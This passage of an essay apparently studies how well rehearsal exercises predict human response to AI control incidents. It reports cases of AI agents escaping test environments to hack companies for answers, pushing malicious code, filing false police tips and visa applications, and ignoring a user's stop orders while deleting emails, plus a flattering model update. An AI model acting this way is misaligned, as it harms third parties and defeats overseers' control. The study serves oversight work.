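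We don't know how much the drills helped in Boston, because we can't tell how the response would have gone if the bombs had exploded across town at four in the morning. Most of the evidence that they helped is the judgement of people who took part, as in the Manchester study. But rehearsal might plausibly have carried over better in Boston than in New Orleans because surgeons and paramedics had promised to do their normal jobs for more patients at once, with equipment they already had. They didn't need another agency to order it, and no one stood to lose by helping quickly. Engineers who restore a crashed service are in a somewhat similar position, but executives who have to withdraw a profitable model are not.

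Eric Goralnick, who worked on emergency preparedness at another Boston hospital, told HealthLeaders that preparation had made a huge difference. He also said the bombing taught as much as 1,000 drills, which suggests that the drills had left a lot out.

### Nuclear decisions in war games

Military planners used war games long before anyone rehearsed AI incidents, and they have always argued about whether players make the choices real leaders would. RAND, which ran the robot insurgency exercise in 2025, built the first political-military simulations in the early 1950s. Its mathematicians and social scientists both wanted to know how nuclear weapons would affect war and politics. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how the mathematicians were quick to launch the weapons in the games, while the social scientists held back.

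Those games, run by two departments of the same organisation, would have given opposite predictions of a president's behaviour. The two groups thought about war differently and may have built their views into the rules, so the results can't show whether the players or the games caused the difference. Either explanation raises doubts about RAND's 2025 exercise, in which junior analysts sometimes played cabinet members.

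In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) used declassified records of Cold War games in which senior US officials faced a possible nuclear war. These officials were much closer to the real decision than the American public, which other researchers had surveyed about nuclear weapons. As the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* points out, the public doesn't make that decision. In the games, the officials decided not to launch. They wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

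Real leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons too. Reviewing Pauly's "Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?" in *Article Review 120*, Ludvik (2019) observes that historically the answer has been no, with President Truman in 1945 as the only exception.

The match between players and leaders is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the games predict real decisions. Someone who had never seen a war game could have predicted "no launch" in every crisis since 1945 and been right each time. Researchers would need crises in which leaders did launch to show that the games improve on that guess, and there have been none. The officials' reasons are more informative than their choices, and Pauly mainly wanted to know why leaders hold back. But those reasons may partly reflect what players were willing to say in front of colleagues.

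The players also lost nothing by holding back, just as participants in an AI exercise lose nothing by halting a system, whereas a president who holds back in a real crisis might lose a war. Real presidents have still chosen caution when they had a lot to lose by it, perhaps because the alternative was so terrible. An executive deciding whether to halt a model may be far less certain that carrying on is dangerous.

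The organisers of these games also rarely ran the same scenario twice or recorded results as numbers, so it's hard to know whether even the same players would make the same choice again.

### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke criticises disaster preparation more harshly. Clarke examined plans for events such as nuclear attacks, reactor meltdowns and huge oil spills, and concluded that some had no chance of working. Governments and companies kept them anyway, because the plans reassured the public and the organisations themselves that somebody was in control. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents". Examples include the plans companies had for cleaning up oil in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989.

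In an article on the abandoned Shoreham nuclear power station, Clarke and Charles Perrow add that organisations use such plans to justify ever more complex systems, despite having little or no experience of the emergencies the plans cover. This applies well to AI companies, which have rehearsed few control incidents and keep giving their agents more access.

The reports organisations write afterwards may be no better. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that officials often produce lists of lessons to prove that they have "done something" about a disaster. They are hard to prove wrong because it is hard to test whether anyone has learned.

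Game designers usually reply that their games are meant to explore possibilities, not to forecast. Sean Fontenot, who planned the Hurricane Pam exercise for Louisiana, told the Senate committee something similar. Pam's organisers wanted to develop a plan, not test one, so they did no formal evaluation. They hoped for a "70 percent start" and thought they had got it. Pam did rather well by that standard. It produced drafts that responders used, and its flaws were mostly those of an unfinished plan.

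The reply is a good defence of the people who design games, but Clarke's complaint is about how organisations use the results. Participants in the Pam workshop wrote down 600 buses in good faith, and New Orleans's emergency chief told them that the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The number became a fantasy over the next month, as officials kept treating it as part of a plan while no agency hired a driver. An AI company does nothing wrong by holding an exploratory tabletop, but the designers' defence doesn't cover citing the exercise to a regulator as proof of how fast the company can stop an agent.

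Clarke's examples show that fantasy documents exist, but not how common they are. A plan for cleaning up oil looks absurd after it has failed in a spill, and sociologists are less likely to study plans that worked well enough.

### The exercises that nobody remembers

Every pair of exercise and event described here has the same weakness. Hurricane Pam is famous because Katrina followed it. FEMA had chosen 25 disaster scenarios, in order of risk, and New Orleans came first. A month after Pam, officials in another part of Louisiana planned to rehearse a lightning strike on a benzene pump at a chemical plant, according to FEMA (2004). If no such strike followed, nobody had a reason to compare that exercise with a real event. Local officials near one Virginia nuclear plant hold drills every other year, and the UK inquiry's timeline of key exercises runs from 2003 to 2018, but few people could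 name any of these exercises except Cygnus.

The comparison also leaves out crises that nobody rehearsed. If agencies sometimes handle those crises well, that is evidence about how much exercises matter, but it wouldn't appear in an article about how an exercise predicted a disaster.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 100 cities rehearse a flood, and half do well and half do badly. Floods then hit ten cities from each group, and five responses fail in each. The exercises had no predictive value, since half the responses failed whatever the result of the rehearsal. But investigators usually study failures, and they would find that five of the ten failures followed a poor exercise, which would look like a clear warning. Those five cases could each lead to a Senate hearing, while the five cities that did badly in rehearsal but coped well with the flood would probably get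 little attention.

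## How did people respond to the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Nobody has published a rehearsal of any of the best-known AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, so we can't compare what people did with what they had said in an exercise they would do. But several of the organisations involved have published dates, and OpenAI has published times to the minute. We can use these to see which parts of the response took the most time and whether a tabletop exercise would have covered them.

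Most of these incidents happened while a company or institute was testing or training a model. Halting a test delays some work but doesn't cut off a customer's payments, so the incidents are better evidence of how quickly people notice trouble than of what they will give up to stop it.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier signs of trouble, but staff didn't connect any of them with Hugging Face until 20 July.

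| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
| Saturday 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test needn't stop |
| Sunday 5 July | An outage, and evidence that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
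| Friday 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert about unusual activity on internal systems | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC |
| Monday 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face |

The most informative entry is from 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The responders correctly worked out which test was involved, and that its agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. They still advised against stopping the test. OpenAI doesn't explain why. They probably weren't worried about disruption, since no customer depended on the test. More plausibly, tracing the alert to a hacking test may have reassured them, because such a test is supposed to produce activity that looks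 like hacking. They would have needed to drop that explanation before the danger became obvious, much as the surprised pilots had to drop theirs.

Tabletop players who heard the same facts from a facilitator would probably have said "stop the test", but the on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether the alert mattered.

The response on 5 July would have been sensible for an ordinary security breach. Staff took the damaged service offline, preserved the evidence, removed the credential that agents had shared and told the supplier about the flaw. At 00:06 UTC on the day after testing resumed, agents were on the internet again. Staff had repaired the service, but the leaders of the incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. A team could rehearse all of these steps, carry them out well and still fail, because the agents were the source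 of the trouble.

By 17 July, OpenAI worried that it might be one of the victims. The alert that led to the real explanation came two days later, at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. One agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began.

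All three security alerts in the table came on a weekend, one of them the Independence Day weekend. This could be a coincidence, since OpenAI doesn't blame staffing for any delay and its on-call staff may work in several time zones. But a tabletop that starts at 8:50 on a weekday, with every decision-maker already in the room, doesn't require anyone to find them first.

Containment also took several steps. OpenAI had fully blocked new runs of the test by 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July, staff shut down another version they had missed. Containment therefore took at least five and a half hours or about ten days, depending on what counts as stopped.

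OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it doesn't appear to have published a target time for stopping a test. Its Preparedness Framework mainly covers safeguards for models it plans to release, and the model behind this incident was never meant for release. So outsiders can't say OpenAI broke a promise about response times.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The wait on 19 July was about 11 times the second limit. The decision on 27 June is harder to judge against this rule, because the responders knew the activity was real and apparently thought it harmless. Someone equally confident could call the next alarm a false positive and let the test run.

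### The company that was attacked

Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July, so Hugging Face probably detected it on or near the first day. It may therefore have taken hours to detect the attack and days to contain it, which would mean that detection is not always the slower step.

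Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". At the time it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

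The responders at Hugging Face used AI themselves. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that they turned to a Chinese model running on the company's own machines. Safeguards on commercial models may be one reason to do this. An attack log is full of attack commands, and a model that refuses to help hackers may also refuse to explain those commands to a defender. A tabletop player who says "we'd have the AI go through the logs" assumes that the model won't refuse. Responders who first discover a refusal during an attack have to find and set up another model while the intruder is still inside.

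OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the day after. The headline about ten days makes OpenAI sound slow to disclose, but nearly all of that time passed before it knew it had anything to disclose.

Early accounts can also change. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face first reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials, then added a detailed timeline and findings about customer content on 27 July.

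### One hour at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. One agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a fast response once staff knew of the problem. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

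The activity had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for more than two days. Even assuming the shortest interval those dates allow, about 98% of the time between the start of the activity and its containment passed before anyone detected it.

Outsiders objected before AISI stopped the runs. A maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it safely in an isolated environment. Presumably neither could have known that it came from a government test. Nobody at AISI was watching the test live, and AISI found the activity through general network monitoring. It says that "the margin between failure and success was narrow" in several cases and depended on human vigilance, which came from someone outside AISI in the most serious case.

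AISI also had a recent warning from OpenAI, which had disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. The cases weren't identical, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, but both involved hacking tests with the usual safeguards off. AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Staff had made the judgement calmly, with time to think, before more capable models arrived.

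After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised not to resume them until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made these changes and could resume most testing. AISI gave up about two months of some of its most important work to keep its promise. It judged its own compliance, but keeping a real promise is still a better sign than making one in an exercise. AISI is a limited guide to how a company would act, because it has no customers to lose or competitors to fall behind.

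### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic discovered its first incidents because of OpenAI's. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began reviewing its own hacking tests and found signs that models had reached the internet. It stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude models, told they were in a simulation, had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, so that incident went undetected for 12 to 16 weeks.

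Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew that the test machines were connected to the internet. The officials who planned for Hurricane Pam had a similar misunderstanding about who would provide the buses. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

In one case, a model published harmful software on a public site for programmers. The site's automated security removed it after about an hour, before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. A team that measured only containment time would appear to have responded well, even though no person had acted.

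Anthropic later counted four such incidents. In a wider search, it relied on a Claude model to check the conduct of Claude models. Claude read 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

In late September, Anthropic discovered another group of incidents. Most attention went to a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to the Philadelphia police while doing practice tasks on websites. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. The department's system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

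A model had also filed visa applications with the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the department about the applications on 8 October. The department hadn't processed any of them.

Anthropic promised on 30 July to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, but it then took at least several weeks to find the August visa applications. The July announcement concerned hacking tests and the applications came from a different kind of work, so Anthropic didn't clearly break its promise, but the delay shows how narrowly an organisation can apply a lesson. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the company has since restricted some kinds of internet access during this stage of training.

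### Police, the White House and Congress

The Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 9 to report it. Nine days is still a long time to leave police unaware of a false lead in a murder case, and longer than Anthropic had taken in July. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials later met the company's representatives.

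The White House focused on getting companies to report incidents. On 9 October, its AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the task force didn't explain what would happen to a company that failed to comply. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that within days, the task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process.

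A duty to report immediately might have shortened the wait in Philadelphia by nine days, but it couldn't have reduced the other 72 because a company can't report what it hasn't found. Such a duty might even discourage companies from searching. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report, which sets out what engineers knew and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in.

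Congress reacted quickly, partly because a bill had already been drafted. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for it. The bill would let the government order large developers to suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and would require developers to have the technical means to comply. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the draft was dated 13 July, before either Hugging Face or OpenAI had said anything publicly. The bill's reporting duty would apply only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so developers might not have to report the incident that its sponsors cited.

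Another member of Congress, Greg Casar (2026), pressed Anthropic for its logs and asked how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environment. In a letter of 2 September, Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs or fully answered most of the questions, so outsiders have only the cases that the company chose to describe.

### When somebody was watching

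Two earlier cases went differently because the people affected could see the problem. Both required someone to stop an AI system quickly, though neither involved a break-in and the first wasn't a control incident.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI described its response in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. By Sunday 27 April, complaints and internal signals had made the problem clear, and staff changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took roughly two days to detect the problem and roughly two more to contain it. It couldn't simply switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it had to replace the model without breaking anything else.

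Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. As on 27 June 2026, some people noticed a sign of the problem and others decided it wasn't enough to act on.

The second case, in February 2026, took minutes. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and told it not to act without approval. By Yue's account, the agent began deleting emails anyway and continued despite messages from Yue's phone telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox.

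Yue immediately noticed the agent misbehaving and wanted to stop it, but was delayed because the stop mechanism didn't work from where Yue was. Someone who had calmly promised to stop the agent as soon as it misbehaved would have been sincere, and right about their own intentions. This is one person's story about an inbox, but an on-call engineer could face the same delay with much more at stake.

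Sy and Hudgins of PBS News report that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, forced Anthropic to disable a new and powerful model. This shows that a leading company can withdraw such a model, which might have reassured RAND's players. But the government made the decision, so the case is weak evidence of whether executives would have made it themselves.

### Was the delay in detection?

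The table compares the cases but has no column for the time of the decision to stop, because the organisations rarely published it. OpenAI gives the times of the alert and the start of the shutdown on 19 July to the minute, but doesn't say when someone made that decision. Tabletop exercises mostly rehearse this decision, so even these detailed accounts omit the time that would be most useful to compare.

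| Incident | Onset | Detection | Containment | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July, by OpenAI | About 13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July |
| AISI's hacking test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | Before AISI published its report in August |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | Apparently over before detection | 27 July |
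| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Nothing left to stop | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | Late September | Over before detection | 8 October |
| ChatGPT update | 25 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | Public explanation on 29 April |
| Yue's inbox | February 2026 | At once | Minutes | Not needed |

In the five testing and training cases, most of the delay came before the organisation running the AI knew what had happened. An exercise that opens with "one of your agents has sent a false tip to the police" would skip 72 of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case. In several cases, players would also be trying to stop something that had already ended by itself. Detection was slow where agents worked unattended and nobody read what they did until later, a pattern that did not hold in the two cases with a user present.

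The OpenAI case complicates this explanation because its timings depend on what counts as detection. If the count starts at the first confirmed access to Hugging Face's internal data, on 11 July, and ends at the alert on 19 July, detection took more than eight days, and OpenAI then began to act within six hours. But agents had taken control of OpenAI's internal service on the evening of 26 June, and staff were investigating an alert about them the next day. Counted from then, detection took about a day and lasting containment took more than three weeks. Both counts are reasonable, because the responders in June saw the activity but did not recognise the danger.

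Better monitoring would alert people to a problem sooner, but they wouldn't necessarily act on it sooner. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but an alert had reached its staff two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue.

The published cases also leave out the fastest and slowest detections. When software blocks an agent in its first minute, the company usually has no incident to announce, and the slowest detections are missing because nobody has found those incidents yet. Anthropic found its April case only because an embarrassing incident at another company prompted it to look, and the victims it reached had noticed nothing. These omissions bias estimates of detection time in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which bias is larger.

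Nearly all the dates come from organisations describing their own conduct. OpenAI published several facts that make it look bad, including the advice of 27 June, and this gives some reason to trust the rest of its account. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. AISI's report makes this less likely, because AISI is a government institute with no model to sell and it described similar behaviour.

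These incidents do little to test the worry that people will hesitate when stopping a system has serious downsides. AISI ended its runs within an hour, and Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found a problem, much as their staff would probably have promised in an exercise. But neither had to disconnect a paying customer. OpenAI's rollback of the ChatGPT update affected a live product, but the company had an earlier version ready. None of these organisations had to decide on its own authority, while harm was under way, whether to let a profitable system run or leave its customers with nothing.

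## What would make an exercise a better guide?

Organisers can make an exercise more like a real incident by running it without warning or a facilitator, and by giving participants something to lose if they stop the system. They can also try to bring what participants do in a real incident closer to what they said they would do, through training, plans or software that acts for them. Nobody seems to have tested whether either approach improves predictions of how people oversee AI, so the evidence comes from other fields.

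### Drills without warning

Airline pilots who had practised stall recovery that day still handled a stall much worse when it surprised them. A drill that staff expect therefore probably makes them look better than they are. *GENESISS 2*, a review of simulations held on working hospital wards, found that organisers mainly used unannounced drills to check a system or measure performance, and announced ones to train people.

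An unannounced drill is a good measurement only if staff believe it is real. In *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases*, a study of New York health centres in 2015 and 2016, about 95% of participants found the drills plausible. But people can find a drill plausible and still suspect it isn't real. Organisers could ask participants afterwards whether and when they suspected a drill, then calculate the results with and without those who did.

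Frequent drills give staff more reason to suspect that a real incident is a drill. Suppose a team has a drill every month and a real incident once a year. An engineer who assumes that any alarming event is a drill will be right 12 times out of 13, but might spend several minutes of the real incident deciding whether to respond. Holding fewer drills would help, though even two a year would outnumber the incidents. It would also help to require staff to treat every event as real until a named person calls it off.

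People can also mistake a drill for a real event and act on it, as an officer did in Hawaii. Even a drill that goes to plan can leave something dangerous behind. *Simulation in the clinical setting* warns that organisers might forget to remove dummy medication from a ward. At an AI company, they might forget to remove a fake credential that opens a real system.

Staff may object to the extra work. In *IN SITU*, a study of drills in emergency medicine, a healthcare assistant complained that colleagues have to cover for anyone who leaves real patients to join a simulation. A nurse said that after an unannounced drill, people go straight back to work without a proper discussion. This is a serious drawback for training, but matters less if the aim is to measure how quickly people respond. Surprise may not be the main burden. *GENESISS 2* cites a comparison in which staff who had an hour's notice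 reported about as much stress as those who had none, though an hour isn't much notice.

### No alarm at the start

Unannounced drills can also test whether staff detect a problem, if nobody tells them that something is wrong. In the avian influenza drills that Kyaw and colleagues ran, timing began when an actor posing as a patient walked in. If nobody asked about sick contacts, the actor told the clinician about a duck anyway. Staff still identified the patient as being at risk of avian influenza in only 45 of 71 drills (63%). A clinician saw the actor in all but five of the 73 drills, so in at least 21 drills the clinician or their team seems to have heard about the duck without connecting it to avian influenza.

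An AI company could plant harmless imitations of an agent's misbehaviour in its logs, then time how long staff take to report them. Anthropic did something similar when it swapped one permission request for a dangerous command. But real incidents in 2026 took days to months to detect, so a drill that ends after an afternoon would miss most of the delay. The organisers could leave the evidence in place for two weeks and record any team that hasn't noticed it by then as "more than 14 days". Dropping those teams from the results would make the average detection time look far too short.

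Planted evidence takes up analysts' time and could distract them from a real warning. Organisers therefore need to know where all of it is and be ready to remove it. They also shouldn't set the company's monitoring software to ignore the planted evidence, because people will often depend on that software to detect a real incident.

### Real tools and the people on call

Software companies that deliberately break their own systems offer the closest existing model for a better exercise. *Google DiRT* dates Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme to 2006. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes it as an annual, multi-day event in which Google broke live systems and kept key experts and leaders out, to see whether everyone else could cope.

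One year the organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by shutting down a data centre. Some teams tried to keep their services going by moving them to their own workstations, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters too. The shutdown also broke the login systems in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations. The engineers had nothing left to do, so they all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafes.

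The programme also tested written plans. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers discovered that the line could hold only 40. During another call, somebody put the line on hold, and everyone had to listen to the hold music. In a separate test, a data centre running on backup generators had to buy diesel without the usual approvals from headquarters. Google had an emergency spending procedure, but the staff didn't know where to find it, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

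In a tabletop exercise, "we'd join the emergency call" and "we'd use the emergency spending procedure" would both have sounded like good answers. The people who gave them would have been wrong because they didn't know what happened when somebody tried, not because they misjudged their courage or incentives.

Google's tests occupied hundreds of staff, caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. Limoncelli (2012), describing in *DevOps* what it was like to be tested, calls it a "week of hell". To limit the damage, a technical team reviewed each test beforehand, every test had a plan for undoing it, and a command centre monitored them all and could step in. Google also exempted services that it already knew would fail. This is sensible, but anyone using the results as a forecast would have to count those services as failures.

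These stories show that live tests find gaps that discussion would miss. They don't show whether doing well in a test predicts doing well in a real outage, because Krishnan doesn't compare the two. Live tests would also be harder for an AI company than for Google. Google's engineers can switch a data centre back on, but no responsible company would let a dangerous agent loose for practice. The organisers would have to use a harmless script that imitates the agent, and a script won't adapt or hide as a capable agent might.

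They could run the script on a copy of the company's systems, but Krishnan warns that such copies can be set up quite differently from the real systems. West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight*, a commentary on government cybersecurity, that teams don't need an exact replica to train effectively. That is probably true for training analysts to investigate an attack. But a forecast of how long a shutdown will take depends on small details that a copy is likely to get wrong, such as who holds which permission. In West and Gologorsky's own exercises, the written procedure left out people the response needed, and they suggest checking whether contact lists are up to date.

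### A real cost for stopping

Organisers would find it harder to reproduce the consequences of halting a system. They could hold the drill on an internal service that colleagues depend on, so that an engineer who halts it interrupts other people's work and has to explain why. They could also arrange for a willing customer to call and complain.

*Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, a review by Low, Sandercock and colleagues, cites research on athletes suggesting that real consequences raise anxiety more than a harder task does. The consequences in the experiments it covers included cash prizes, assessment by coaches and chores such as cleaning a changing room. An AI company that wants a realistic drill should probably focus less on effects such as flashing lights and more on real consequences, such as other people's disapproval.

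Penalising a team for halting an agent in a drill can teach it the wrong lesson. If the team loses part of its budget whenever it halts the agent, and nothing when it waits, it will learn to wait. The organisers would also have to deduct money for the harm the imaginary agent does in the meantime, and the amounts they chose would then determine the right answer. It seems safer to let a halt cause some real inconvenience and keep the result out of anyone's pay or performance review.

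This only helps with engineers' decisions, because no drill can make an executive feel the loss of a market to a competitor.

### Practice under pressure

Stress exposure training, in which people practise under gradually increasing pressure, could improve forecasts without any change to the tabletop exercise. If the training makes people perform under stress more like they do when calm, their calm predictions become more accurate.

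Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, pooled 37 studies of this training with 1,837 participants. In three stages, people learned how stress works, practised ways of coping with it, and then used them in increasingly realistic conditions. The researchers reported the training's effects as correlations between having the training and doing better, where 0 means no effect.

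| What the studies measured | Effect of training (r) |
|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the task itself | 0.51 |
| Less anxiety in general at the time | 0.37 |
| Better performance | 0.30 |
| Better performance, when people acted out the coping skills | 0.48 |
| Better performance, when people only imagined using them | 0.16 |

The last two rows are a reason for caution about tabletop exercises, because talking through a response is closer to imagining it than to acting it out. The training also improved performance less in larger groups. But only one of the performance tests took place outside a laboratory. Most of the comparison groups also had no training of any kind, so some of the benefit may come from receiving attention and expecting to improve.

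Low and colleagues pooled 14 newer studies, ten on sport and four on police shooting, with 394 participants. Their comparison is fairer because the control groups practised the same skills without the added pressure. After they removed one extreme result, people who had trained under pressure did 0.67 standard deviations better in a high-pressure test, with a plausible range of 0.41 to 0.94. The average person trained this way would do better than about 75 of 100 people who had practised calmly. In one experiment, police officers who had trained against an opponent who fired back were 14 percentage points more accurate than the control group.

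The training seemed to help people perform while anxious rather than calm them down. In an experiment with dart players, both groups were still anxious in the final test, but those who had practised while anxious kept up their performance. Players who were exposed to pressure without throwing darts did not get this benefit. For an AI company, this suggests that engineers should practise revoking credentials under pressure, and that a stressful lecture about rogue agents wouldn't be enough.

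It's much less clear whether the benefits last or carry over to real events. The studies tested participants under the same kind of pressure they had trained with, usually soon after training, and only one of the 14 tested them again later. Putting a golf ball also has little in common with deciding whether an alert is serious. A 2026 position statement from Exercise and Sports Science Australia, *Performance Under Pressure in Sport*, still relies on the same 14 studies.

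### If-then plans

A cheaper method is for people to decide in advance exactly when they will act and what they will do. Psychologists call these if-then plans implementation intentions. For example, a person could turn the goal "I will stop a dangerous agent" into the plan "If an agent uses a credential that nobody gave it, I will revoke all its access and then ring the security lead".

Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, explain how the plans are supposed to work. Making the plan helps the situation in the "if" part come to mind more easily, so people notice it sooner. It also links the situation to the action, so they can begin without stopping to deliberate. In one experiment, participants meant to collect a food coupon on their way to a cafeteria. Of those who had planned when, where and how to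 collect it, 80% did so, compared with 50% of the others.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found that planning improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. A later meta-analysis of 642 tests found benefits between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people cared a lot about the goal.

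These averages may overstate the effect on overseers, because some of the studies relied on people's own reports of their behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health behaviour in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour, but only from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively.

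Some evidence suggests that if-then plans hold up under stress. In *Go no-go performance under psychosocial stress*, Scholz, La Marca and colleagues randomly assigned 42 men to rest or take a standard stress test, which involves giving an improvised speech on camera. The men then had to respond to some signals and ignore others. According to Wieber and colleagues, stress made the men worse at this if they had only the standard instructions, but not if they had an if-then plan. The result is promising but tentative, because each of the four groups had only about ten men. In *Intention Retrieval and Deactivation Following an Acute Psychosocial Stressor*, Walser, Fischer and colleagues (2013) found that stress didn't make people forget to carry out an intended action, so forgetting may not be the main problem that plans need to prevent.

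An experiment with opiate addicts in withdrawal comes closer to the strong feelings that Loewenstein describes. All of them wanted to write a CV by the end of the day. 80% of those who had planned when and where to write it finished, compared with none of the control group, who had planned their lunch instead.

Plans can also make people less flexible. In *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, if-then plans helped people respond efficiently while conditions stayed the same but made them worse at adapting when conditions changed, apparently because they had learned less about the results of their actions. AI agents change every few months, so an old plan could easily lead an engineer to revoke the wrong credential.

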